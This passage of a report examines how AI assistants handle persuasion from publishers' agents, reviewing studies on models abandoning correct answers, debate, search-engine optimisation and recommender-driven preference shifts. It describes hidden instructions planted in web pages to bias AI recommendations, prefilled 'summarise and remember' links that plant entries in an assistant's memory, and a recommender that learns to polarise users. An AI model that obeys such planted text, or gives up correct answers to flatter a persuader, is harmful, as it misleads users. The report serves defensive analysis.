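Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula for whether such challenges help overall. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *k* the share of those right answers that the model gives up, and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects. Accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. For the selective assistant, this is 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, so accuracy rises from 60% to 86%.

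The challenges help only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is 89 per cent here. An assistant that starts out right 95 per cent of the time has few errors to correct, so it loses more by giving up a tenth of its right answers than it gains from corrections. An assistant that is more accurate on its own therefore has to be more selective about which arguments it accepts.

### Several attempts to persuade

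*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta try to persuade each other of 961 debatable claims and of false answers to 817 factual questions. The listener first rated its agreement with the claim from 1 to 5. In the longer version, the persuader then had up to four attempts before the listener gave a final rating. The score is the change in agreement divided by the largest change possible in that direction. A listener that moves from 2 to 4 has moved two of the three points available, so the score is 0.67.

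GPT-4o was more than 50 per cent more resistant to false claims than Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. It resisted a single argument on debatable claims fairly well, but over several turns it became easier to persuade than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Most persuaders had their greatest effect in the first two attempts. Listeners' agreement with false claims tended to drop when they had to give a final decision, so a test that stopped at the last reply would have overstated how far they had moved. In an updated summary from 2026, Bozdag and colleagues add that o4-mini, a small reasoning model, was both persuasive and hard to persuade.

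These scores can't show whether a model has good judgement or is just stubborn. Every claim in the factual half is false, so a model that never changed its answer would get the best possible score, and the debatable half has no right answers.

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) measured how often models accept bad arguments and reject good ones in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. They asked nine models hard multiple-choice questions, then made three misleading appeals when the model was right and three corrective ones when it was wrong. On knowledge questions, GPT-4o gave up 51 per cent of its right answers and corrected 85 per cent of its wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave up 97 per cent and corrected 99 per cent, so it agreed with nearly anything.

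Better arguments didn't make the models more discerning. With the two OpenAI models, an appeal to evidence corrected about 8 percentage points more of their errors than simply repeating the answer did, but it also made them give up about 9 points more of their right answers. With the small open models, repetition worked about as well as any argument.

### Sound reasons and invented ones

A publisher's agent will usually give reasons, so the assistant has to tell sound reasons from ones that only seem sound. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o, which first diagnosed 308 medical cases and got 216 right. A clinician then told it that its answer was wrong and named another, with or without supporting reasoning. When GPT-4o had been wrong, the clinician gave the right answer, and any reasoning was valid. When it had been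 right, the clinician gave a wrong answer, and any reasoning was text GPT-4o had written earlier after being told that this answer was correct.

When given no reasoning, GPT-4o corrected 20 per cent of its errors and gave up 1 per cent of its right answers. Valid reasoning raised the share of errors it corrected to 94 per cent, and invented reasoning raised the share of right answers it gave up to 31 per cent. So GPT-4o could distinguish valid from invented reasoning to some extent, but not well enough to make listening safe in general. By Lee's formula, if it heard valid reasoning whenever it was wrong and invented reasoning whenever it was right, its accuracy would rise from 70 to 76 per cent. A model with the same two rates that started at 80 per cent would fall to about 74.

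Claims about the speaker also mattered, even for a newer model. With no information about the clinician's record, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected 32 per cent of its errors and gave up 1.6 per cent of its right answers. When told that the clinician had been right in the last nine cases and Claude wrong in all of them, it corrected 70 per cent of its errors and gave up 11 per cent of its right answers, though it saw none of those cases. Because the prompt combined praise of the clinician with criticism of Claude, it isn't clear which had the greater effect. Either way, the result is another reason to get a publisher's record from the operator rather than from the publisher's agent.

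Citing an authority can also make a model less likely to change its answer. When a message said that three physicians all chose the same wrong answer, GPT-4o gave up 22 per cent of its correct answers. When the message added that the current clinical guideline supported GPT-4o's original answer, the model gave up fewer than 1 per cent. The guideline happened to support the correct answer, but GPT-4o never looked it up, and a publisher's agent could just as easily cite an industry standard that favours its own guide.

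### Training a model to resist selectively

One remedy is to train the model on conversations in which it should hold firm. Tan and colleagues did this to Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimisation, a method that shows a model pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely. One version of the training rewarded the model only for refuting misleading appeals, while the other also rewarded it for accepting valid corrections. They compared both with a prompt telling the model to be cautious and critical, which requires no training.

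The second version extends an earlier method called persuasion-balanced training, which also teaches a model to resist persuasion in some conversations and accept it in others. When a stronger and a weaker model discussed a question after that training, their joint answers improved and depended less on which model spoke first. Being less affected by speaking order would be useful to an assistant, because otherwise publishers' agents would compete to reach it first.

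The table shows what the model did after three appeals, on questions of general knowledge and on questions about which reply is safe.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge: right answers given up | Knowledge: errors corrected | Safety: right answers given up | Safety: errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Cautious prompt | 95% | 99% | 81% | 87% |
| Trained to resist | 7% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
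| Trained to resist and accept | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

Training only for resistance produced an assistant that almost never yielded. Balanced training worked well on safety questions, where the model kept most of its right answers and still accepted most corrections. It worked much less well on knowledge questions, where the model still gave up three quarters of its right answers.

The likely reason is that the model was mostly guessing on the knowledge questions, so it had no good basis for deciding which challenges to reject. Even after balanced training, it answered only 38 per cent of those questions correctly before anyone argued with it, compared with 89 per cent of the safety questions.

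Lee found a similar limit by changing a model's internal activity instead of retraining it. Lee applied a signal that made Qwen3-4B, a small open model, stick to its answers. The model stopped yielding entirely, but it also lost nearly all its self-correction. Applying the signal only when the model was right would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points, but using the model's internal state to estimate when it was right gained at most 0.4 points.

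More room to reason helped considerably. Lee challenged Qwen3-4B with only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When replies were limited to 96 tokens (short pieces of text), the model corrected 12 per cent of its errors and gave up 8 per cent of its right answers. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 per cent of its errors and gave up 14 per cent of its right answers, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. An operator that keeps replies short to save money may therefore make its assistant worse at recognising valid criticism. Lee tested only small models, and the challenge contained no argument, so the gain may differ for a large assistant facing a skilled advocate.

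### What the models of late 2026 do under pressure

The best current models are much harder than GPT-4o to talk out of a correct answer, at least in engineering. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up bridges and roofs. In one test, a student presented a correct solution but insisted it was wrong because friends, the professor and the answer key all had a different result.

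Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct work 98.5 per cent of the time, GPT-6 Astra 96.5 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 92.5 per cent. GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model, did so only 46.5 per cent of the time. Some of these failures could reflect weak engineering skills, so Apostolakis and colleagues also counted only the problems each model had solved by itself. GLM-5.3-Flash still rejected the correct solution on half of these, and Gemini 4 Argon on 1.6 per cent.

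When the student's solution contained an error, every model also identified the faulty step at least 90 per cent of the time, so the leading models didn't achieve their firmness by approving everything. But the student in this second test only asked whether the work was correct and didn't defend it. The truss test therefore doesn't cover how the models respond when someone defends an error, as a publisher's agent would defend a faulty comparison of savings accounts.

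Being good at a subject didn't guarantee firmness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5 per cent of the problems but confirmed the student's correct work in only 78 per cent of cases. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, also found that accuracy alone didn't explain the differences between four models under challenge. An operator can't infer from an assistant's mathematics score that it will resist a persistent salesman.

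### Two advocates and a less informed judge

All these tests have only one persuader trying to convince the listener. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that research on persuadable models has mostly left out cases where two parties argue before a third. The main exception is research on debate, which began as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

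In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two copies of a strong model argued for different answers to a question about a story. The judge saw only the debate, not the story, but software marked which quotations were actually in the text. Model judges chose the right answer 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without help, and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 60. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, presumably because persuasive skill helps a debater more when the evidence is on its side.

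Later that year, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the test to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate again helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge had the same material as the debaters, the results were mixed, and the judge sometimes did just as well alone.

An assistant choosing between savings guides is often in the second position, because it can open the guides itself. Reading a guide is more useful than hearing a debate about whether it mentions withdrawal fees. Rival agents are probably more useful on matters the assistant can't easily look up, such as how a site tested the accounts or why it changed its ranking. They should have to quote something the assistant can verify, as the debaters did.

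Another advantage of the debates was that one side always argued for the right answer, which won't always happen with publishers' agents. Two sites that both earn their money from commissions would leave out the credit union even if they argued against each other.

Bad arguments would be easier to reject if honest advocates were more convincing, and there is some evidence that they are. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports this advantage on subjective questions, and Bozdag and colleagues found it for most of their models. But a publisher can give its agent only favourable information about its guide, and the agent will then argue for what it believes is true. The advantage also depends on the listener. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI arguments persuaded unsure people equally well whether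 they were true or false. False arguments did relatively worse with people who were already confident of the truth. If assistants react similarly, an assistant should settle on its own ranking before it hears from either side.

The assistant should also give both sides equal time. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes simulated networks in which some agents promoted positions on public policy. When these persuaders competed, direct exposure to their messages predicted how an agent's position would change in the next round. A publisher that sends ten messages for every one from its rival may therefore win without a better case. The operator can prevent this by allowing each side the same number of messages of the same length, and running the exchange a second time with the order reversed.

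### A test for choosing articles

Most of these experiments use questions with a known answer, so that researchers can tell whether the listener was right to change its mind. The question of which article suits a user often has no known answer, and models may be easier to sway on such questions. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), an early study, the two most persuadable models changed their decision in almost half of the morally ambiguous scenarios, but persuasion was largely ineffective when one choice was clearly right. Gemini 4 Argon's firmness on trusses may therefore be weak evidence of how it would handle a dispute over which of two decent guides is clearer.

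Scores from one kind of persuasion test don't transfer well to another. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares the results of nine published tests on the same fifteen models. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.25, where 1 would mean complete agreement. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. These tests measure how well models persuade, not how well they respond to persuasion, but the disagreement between them is a good reason to test assistants on the task they will do.

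Such a test could use users' own ratings as the correct answers. Several hundred people would each describe what they want to know, read six articles in full without seeing any pitch, and rate how useful each one was. For each person, the assistant would see the request but not the ratings, and choose three of the six articles. A publisher's agent would then argue over several turns for one of the articles left out, and the assistant would choose again. The researchers would pick the promoted article at random, so that agents argued for good and bad articles equally often and equally well.

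The assistant is wrong to accept a replacement that the user rated lower than the original article, and wrong to refuse one she rated higher. Ratings are noisy, so the researchers should ask her to rate some articles again a week later and leave out pairs that she ranks differently the second time.

The test would need two comparisons to isolate the effect of the argument. In one, the assistant chooses again without hearing from anyone, because models change some of their choices even without new information. In the other, it receives the facts from the pitch as a plain list. If the list changes the assistant's choices as much as the pitch does, the facts explain the change. If the pitch changes them more, and mostly towards articles the user rated lower, the assistant is too susceptible to persuasion.

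Researchers should score what the assistant chooses rather than what it says about the argument. Agents in the simulated networks rarely mentioned that their positions had changed, even when separate questions revealed that they had. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) followed persuaded agents into later coding and web research and found no reliable link between how easily an agent was persuaded and how much its later work changed.

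The results would still need adjusting for the share of publishers' pitches that are for better articles. Suppose the assistant accepts 60 per cent of pitches for better articles and 30 per cent of pitches for worse ones. If half of all pitches are for better articles, then out of 100 pitches the user gains from 30 replacements and loses from 15. If only a fifth are, she gains from 12 and loses from 24. Her gains and losses balance when a third of the pitches are for better articles, assuming that a good replacement helps as much as a bad one hurts. An operator could estimate that share by having users rate a random sample of the articles that publishers' agents promote, including those the assistant turned down.

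## What happens when publishers' agents learn what works

An operator's estimate of that share would soon go out of date, because publishers' agents will keep the pitches that work and drop the rest. An assistant that passes a test in June may face quite different messages by December. Its user's interests may also have changed by then, since the articles it brings her affect what she wants to read.

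### The best of twenty descriptions

The finance site's agent can test its wording on the assistant's model in advance and keep learning once its guide is in use. It sends out the best of twenty descriptions that all give the same facts, tracks how often assistants pass the guide on to users, and then writes and tests twenty variations of that description.

Suppose the assistant scores guides out of 100, and a perfect judge would give a particular guide 60. The wording of the guide's description shifts the assistant's score at random, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single description scores 60 on average, but the highest-scoring of twenty descriptions averages about 69. The extra 9 points are error, because the guide itself is no better.

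The table shows how this affects a rival whose guide deserves 65 and who sends only one description.

| Descriptions the finance site tries | Average score of the best one | Chance of beating the better guide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 24% |
| 2 | 62.8 | 37% |
| 5 | 65.8 | 55% |
| 20 | 69.3 | 78% |
| 100 | 72.5 | 92% |

These figures assume that the model reacts to the same wording the same way every time. If scores vary partly by chance from run to run, the site's agent will be misled too, because it will pick a description that happened to score well, and the score will drop when real assistants read it. Testing each description several times reduces this problem and costs the site little.

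The same process can also help users. If the assistant keeps rejecting guides that leave out withdrawal fees, the site's agent will learn to include them.

### Recipes fail, but testing works

Research on generative engine optimisation began with a study that Aggarwal and colleagues released in November 2023. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews it and 44 later studies. Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a query, rewrote one of them, and measured how much of the answer came from that page, giving more weight to text near the start of the answer. Adding quotations raised the page's share from 19.3 to 27.2 per cent, a relative gain of 41 per cent.

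Marketers used the study's result to promise up to 40 per cent more visibility. But the study gave the model the rewritten page directly, so it didn't test whether an AI service would find the page. It also didn't measure visits.

Later studies found that fixed recipes often fail. Martinez cites a 2025 benchmark, C-SEO Bench, in which only three of 54 combinations of technique and subject produced a significant gain. The gains also shrank as more pages used a technique. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) added the search stage that earlier tests had left out. In its tests, rewriting the body of a page made it about 9 per cent less likely to reach the top 20 results and 6 per cent less likely to be cited.

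Publishers' agents do better when they can test their text. In a study of online shopping that Martinez describes, ten of fifteen standard recipes did nothing or backfired, while instructions refined through systematic testing did better. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen methods of raising a product in a model's ranking. When the sender didn't know the deployed ranker's instructions, the most effective method was to query that ranker repeatedly and keep what worked. Text optimised with full access to the model's internal weights did worst.

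Publishers also have to keep adapting to each other. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, a paper from the American bank Capital One, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that the best way to rewrite a page changes as competitors rewrite theirs. They trained a model to read the competing pages and choose a combination of techniques to suit them.

The evidence from live websites is weaker. On one site that Martinez discusses, visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after the owner optimised some pages, but visits to the untouched pages also grew 3.5-fold. A more careful analysis put the effect of the optimisation at 1.8-fold, but a check on the method couldn't rule out chance.

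### Why honest sellers join in

Suppose two savings guides each get 40 recommendations a day when neither tries to manipulate the assistant. If only one does, it gets 60 and the other gets 10. If both do, the assistant distrusts them both and each gets 20. Each guide therefore does better by manipulating the assistant, whether the other does (20 instead of 10) or doesn't (60 instead of 40). But this is a prisoner's dilemma, because when both do it, each gets half as many recommendations as if neither had.

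Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, found this pattern in real AI search services. They built web pages for made-up products, some with hidden instructions to favour the page's own product, and asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to recommend one of four. The owner of an honest page could gain by adding such instructions no matter how many other pages already had them, but all the products were recommended less often as the practice spread. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often declined to recommend anything when several pages tried it, so the user was worse off too.

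A lone manipulator gained a lot. When made-up cameras competed with real ones from established brands, hidden instructions raised the made-up cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0 to 59.4 per cent, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9. Most of these attacks were prompt injection, and the models are now old. But when the researchers had models choose between software plugins, wildly exaggerated claims worked without any instructions, so blocking prompt injection wouldn't have removed the dilemma.

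Sellers who expect to compete for years have some reason to limit manipulation, because it invites competitors to retaliate. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models this as a repeated game and finds that capping the success rate of manipulation does little to reduce the incentive. This is plausible when manipulation is cheap. For example, if an attempt costs $20 and success is worth $1,000, cutting the success rate from 50 to 10 per cent lowers the average return from $500 to $100, still five times the cost.

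### Planting a preference in the assistant's memory

Many assistants save facts about their users between conversations. A publisher that can get its own message into this memory doesn't have to win each recommendation separately. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that ordinary companies were trying to do this. Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and legal services.

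The companies typically offered visitors a button to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some requests also included whole passages of marketing copy. Ready-made tools for building these buttons were freely available.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier cases in its Copilot assistant. Still, even a small risk can add up, because a saved entry affects every later answer. If a user clicks two such buttons a week and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of working, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one company gets into her assistant's memory within a year.

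This method also gets around the developers' rules on whose instructions count. An assistant that gives a web page no authority may still obey the planted request, because it arrives as if the user had typed it. To prevent this, the operator would have to treat text filled in by a link as outside content.

A user can at least find and remove a planted memory. TIME hopes to get its advertisers into the models' built-in knowledge, and if that worked, the user would have no stored memory to delete.

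### When a recommender changes the user

Publishers can also influence what the assistant chooses by changing what the user wants. Most research on this concerns recommender systems, which rank content by how they predict the user will respond. A preference shift is a change in what the user wants caused by what the system showed her.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) shows how a system could learn to cause such a shift without anyone intending it. A simulated recommender shows a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. One user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking a centrist or a right-wing one. In the simulation, articles from the opposing side make a partisan keener on her own side,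 an assumption based on research into social media.

Kasirzadeh and Evans specify only that this effect is positive on average. Suppose that each right-wing article multiplies the user's chance of clicking a left-wing one by 1.05. A recommender that shows her 30 left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average. If it starts with 10 right-wing articles instead, it gets only one click from them, but her chance of clicking a left-wing article rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × 1.05¹⁰, or about 0.65. The remaining 20 left-wing articles then bring 13 clicks, for a total of 14.

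The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that uses trial and error to learn which actions bring the most reward in the long run. It learned much the same strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their tastes, the second quarter showing them mainly right-wing articles, and the second half showing them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user was immune to the effect, and the recommender showed him what he liked.

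A simpler program earned similar rewards by picking the first ten articles at random and then sticking with the source that had done best. The recommender therefore gained little by polarising its users, yet it learned to do so each time the researchers retrained it. This shows that a system rewarded for clicks over a long session can discover and use such an effect. It doesn't measure how strongly real people react, because the researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation.

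### Measuring a preference shift

People's interests change anyway, so it is hard to say which changes are bad. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) avoids the question by comparing the user's preferences with the ones she started with and with the ones she would have developed if the system had shown her content at random. The paper calls the change under random content a natural shift.

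A list of numbers, *x*, describes an item of content, and another list, *u*, describes the user's current preferences. Her engagement with the item is the product *u*·*x*, which is high when the two lists match. If *s* describes the preferences of one of her other versions, the size of the shift is the average of *u*·*x* − *s*·*x*, added up over time. A large total means the user now enjoys content that the other version would not have enjoyed.

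Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. The table shows total engagement with each recommender's selections, measured first against the user's current preferences and then against the two comparisons.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the next click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Aims at long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
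| Aims at long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender looks best to a company that measures only engagement, but its selections had no value when judged by the user's starting preferences. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

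They designed the simulation so that shifting users' preferences would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that real users are more complicated. Their measure can also penalise useful changes. A user who has learned how savings accounts work will lose interest in beginners' guides, and the measure counts this as a shift away from her starting preferences. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate.

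### What real feeds do to people

Field studies of social media suggest that engagement is a poor guide to what people want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. It compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed.

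The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about that side. Yet readers did not prefer the political tweets among them. Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet separately, so this result doesn't just reflect a general dislike of the feed.

A study of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) suggests one reason. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that posts from the accounts people followed tended to match the values they said they held, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the posts that the algorithm promoted from these accounts tended to go against those values, with a correlation of −0.15. People sometimes reply to posts because they object to them, and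 X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An angry reply may therefore lead X to show the user more posts they object to. Epstein and colleagues haven't yet tested whether this causes the mismatch. A personal assistant could make the same mistake if it took a user's complaints about an article as a sign of interest.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested whether changing a person's feed changes how they feel about the opposing political party. In summer 2024, 1,256 people installed a browser extension that could reorder their X feeds. For a week, it moved hostile political posts down for some people and added more of them for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first group's feelings towards the opposing party became 2.1 degrees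 warmer than a control group's, and the second group's became 2.5 degrees colder. These changes are small, and their margins of error nearly reach zero, but the researchers estimate that they match about three years of such change in American society.

About three quarters of the participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. The experiment also produced no significant change in how often people visited, liked or reposted, so a company watching its engagement figures would not have detected the change either. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings about a party, but not what people wanted to read. We don't yet know whether a feed or an assistant gradually changes people's reading tastes in the same way.

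### An assistant that compares platforms

A personal assistant could weaken any single platform's influence over a user. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, points out that each platform sees only its own dealings with a person, while her assistant can see them all. The assistant can collect suggestions from several shops and rank them by its own criteria, which should make limited-time offers and persuasive page layouts matter less.

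Sun also expects the platforms to respond by trying to work out the user's wider situation from the wording of the assistant's request. They or their sellers may also write product data to get past the assistant's checks. The assistant can also make mistakes on its own. If a user asks for a reliable work laptop, it may buy the cheapest one with decent reviews and ignore her unstated wish for something light.

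Sun limits this argument to purchases because people will still read and watch things themselves. An assistant can filter articles for a user, but it can't enjoy them for her. Even if it handles her shopping perfectly, the articles it selects could still shift her preferences.

*Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) offers a way to measure who directs a person's attention. Pull is the value a platform delivers to the user, as a share of the most it could deliver given what it knows about her. Push is the same measure for someone who wants to influence what she sees, such as a publisher.

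Suppose an assistant can choose from four articles worth 10, 8, 5 and 2 points to the user, and the finance site's guide is the one worth 2. The assistant shows her three. Readers pay less attention further down a list, so a common formula weights the three places at 1, 0.63 and 0.5. The best list for her is worth 10 + 8 × 0.63 + 5 × 0.5, or about 17.5 points. If the site cares only about its guide's position, the possible lists compare as follows.

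| List shown to the user | Value to her | Pull | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three best articles | 17.5 | 100% | 0% |
| The two best, then the site's guide | 16.0 | 91% | 50% |
| The site's guide, then the two best | 12.3 | 70% | 100% |

An operator could calculate these figures from scores its assistant already produces, and watch whether pull falls as publishers adapt. But pull depends on the user's current preferences. If months of reading the site's guides raise the value she places on them from 2 points to 12, the last list becomes the best one and pull rises to 100 per cent, though it would still be 70 per cent by her original preferences. An operator would need to measure pull against her earlier preferences as well, as Carroll and colleagues do with engagement.

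### Stated preferences and random audits

The most direct remedy is to ask the user what she values instead of inferring it from her clicks. Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by how much participants said they wanted to see them. This ranking contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's, but it may also have favoured tweets that agreed with the reader's politics. A user who wants her assistant to challenge her views would have to tell it to.

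Asking the user takes time, so an assistant might ask about only one article in ten. Her answers can also change as her preferences do. A dated record of earlier answers would help the operator detect this, though it shouldn't bind her to what she wanted a year ago.

Filters can catch some manipulative text, but fluent sales writing is hard to separate from an honest description. *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes such writing moving a hose from tenth place to first. The text was neither harmful nor garbled, which is what existing safety filters look for. In tests by Nimase and colleagues, an AI judge could distinguish every effective method from ordinary text. But when they set the judge to raise few false alarms, text refined by repeated querying kept most of its advantage. A stricter setting would catch more of it, but Martinez warns that it could also penalise small publishers that are only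 describing their products.

A random audit could measure how much a publisher gains from its wording. For one message in twenty, the operator would have another model reword the publisher's text without changing its facts, then compare the assistant's scores for the two versions. In the earlier example, the score of the best of twenty descriptions would fall from about 69 to 60 on average, while an untuned description would score about the same. One comparison proves little because scores vary, but a publisher whose scores fall in hundreds of comparisons has probably tuned its wording to the model.

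The audit also needs consequences. If it covers 5 per cent of messages and detects half of the manipulation in them, a manipulative message has a 2.5 per cent chance of being caught. If manipulation earns the publisher an extra $1 per message, the penalty for each message caught has to exceed $40 to make it unprofitable. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks* suggests increasing the scrutiny of publishers that repeatedly make suspicious edits, which raises their costs each time.

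Operators could also audit the users by giving a group of volunteers assistants that never see publishers' messages. If the other users' stated preferences move towards the most active publishers over six months and the volunteers' don't, the messages are the likely cause, provided the operator assigned people to the two groups at random.

### Less feedback for publishers, more for the user

Querying the deployed ranker gives publishers an advantage, which suggests that operators should limit what publishers can learn from it. The limit would have to be strict, because in the savings example, cutting the number of tries from 100 to 20 lowers the best score only from 72.5 to 69.3, while allowing just two lowers it to 62.8. An operator could report a publisher's total recommendations once a month, without saying which version of a page earned them.

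Limiting feedback slows publishers' adaptation and makes it more expensive, but doesn't stop it. *AgenticGEO* (Yuan and Sun, 2026) trains a small model to imitate an AI search engine's reactions, so the system needs fewer queries to the real engine. A publisher can also open ordinary accounts and pose as a user.

Secrecy also harms users, because an explanation of the assistant's choices lets them notice when it relied on a dubious claim. But Nestaas and colleagues point out that such explanations also show publishers what convinces the model. The operator could reduce this risk by telling users which facts decided the matter without quoting the publisher's wording. Publishers would then learn mainly that accurate fees and current interest rates help, which is what users would want them to learn.

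The user should be able to see everything the assistant remembers about her. Microsoft advises people to check their assistants' saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Few people are likely to do this regularly, and an entry recording that the user trusts a certain finance site may look like something she once said. The assistant could make the check easier by recording where each entry came from and asking her before it saves a preference she didn't type herself.

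That still wouldn't reveal a gradual change in her tastes. The assistant could show her what she asked for in January beside what she has been reading since. If she had asked for comparisons of credit unions and banks, and eight of her last ten articles came from sites that earn commissions from banks, she could decide whether her interests had changed or her assistant had drifted from what she asked for.
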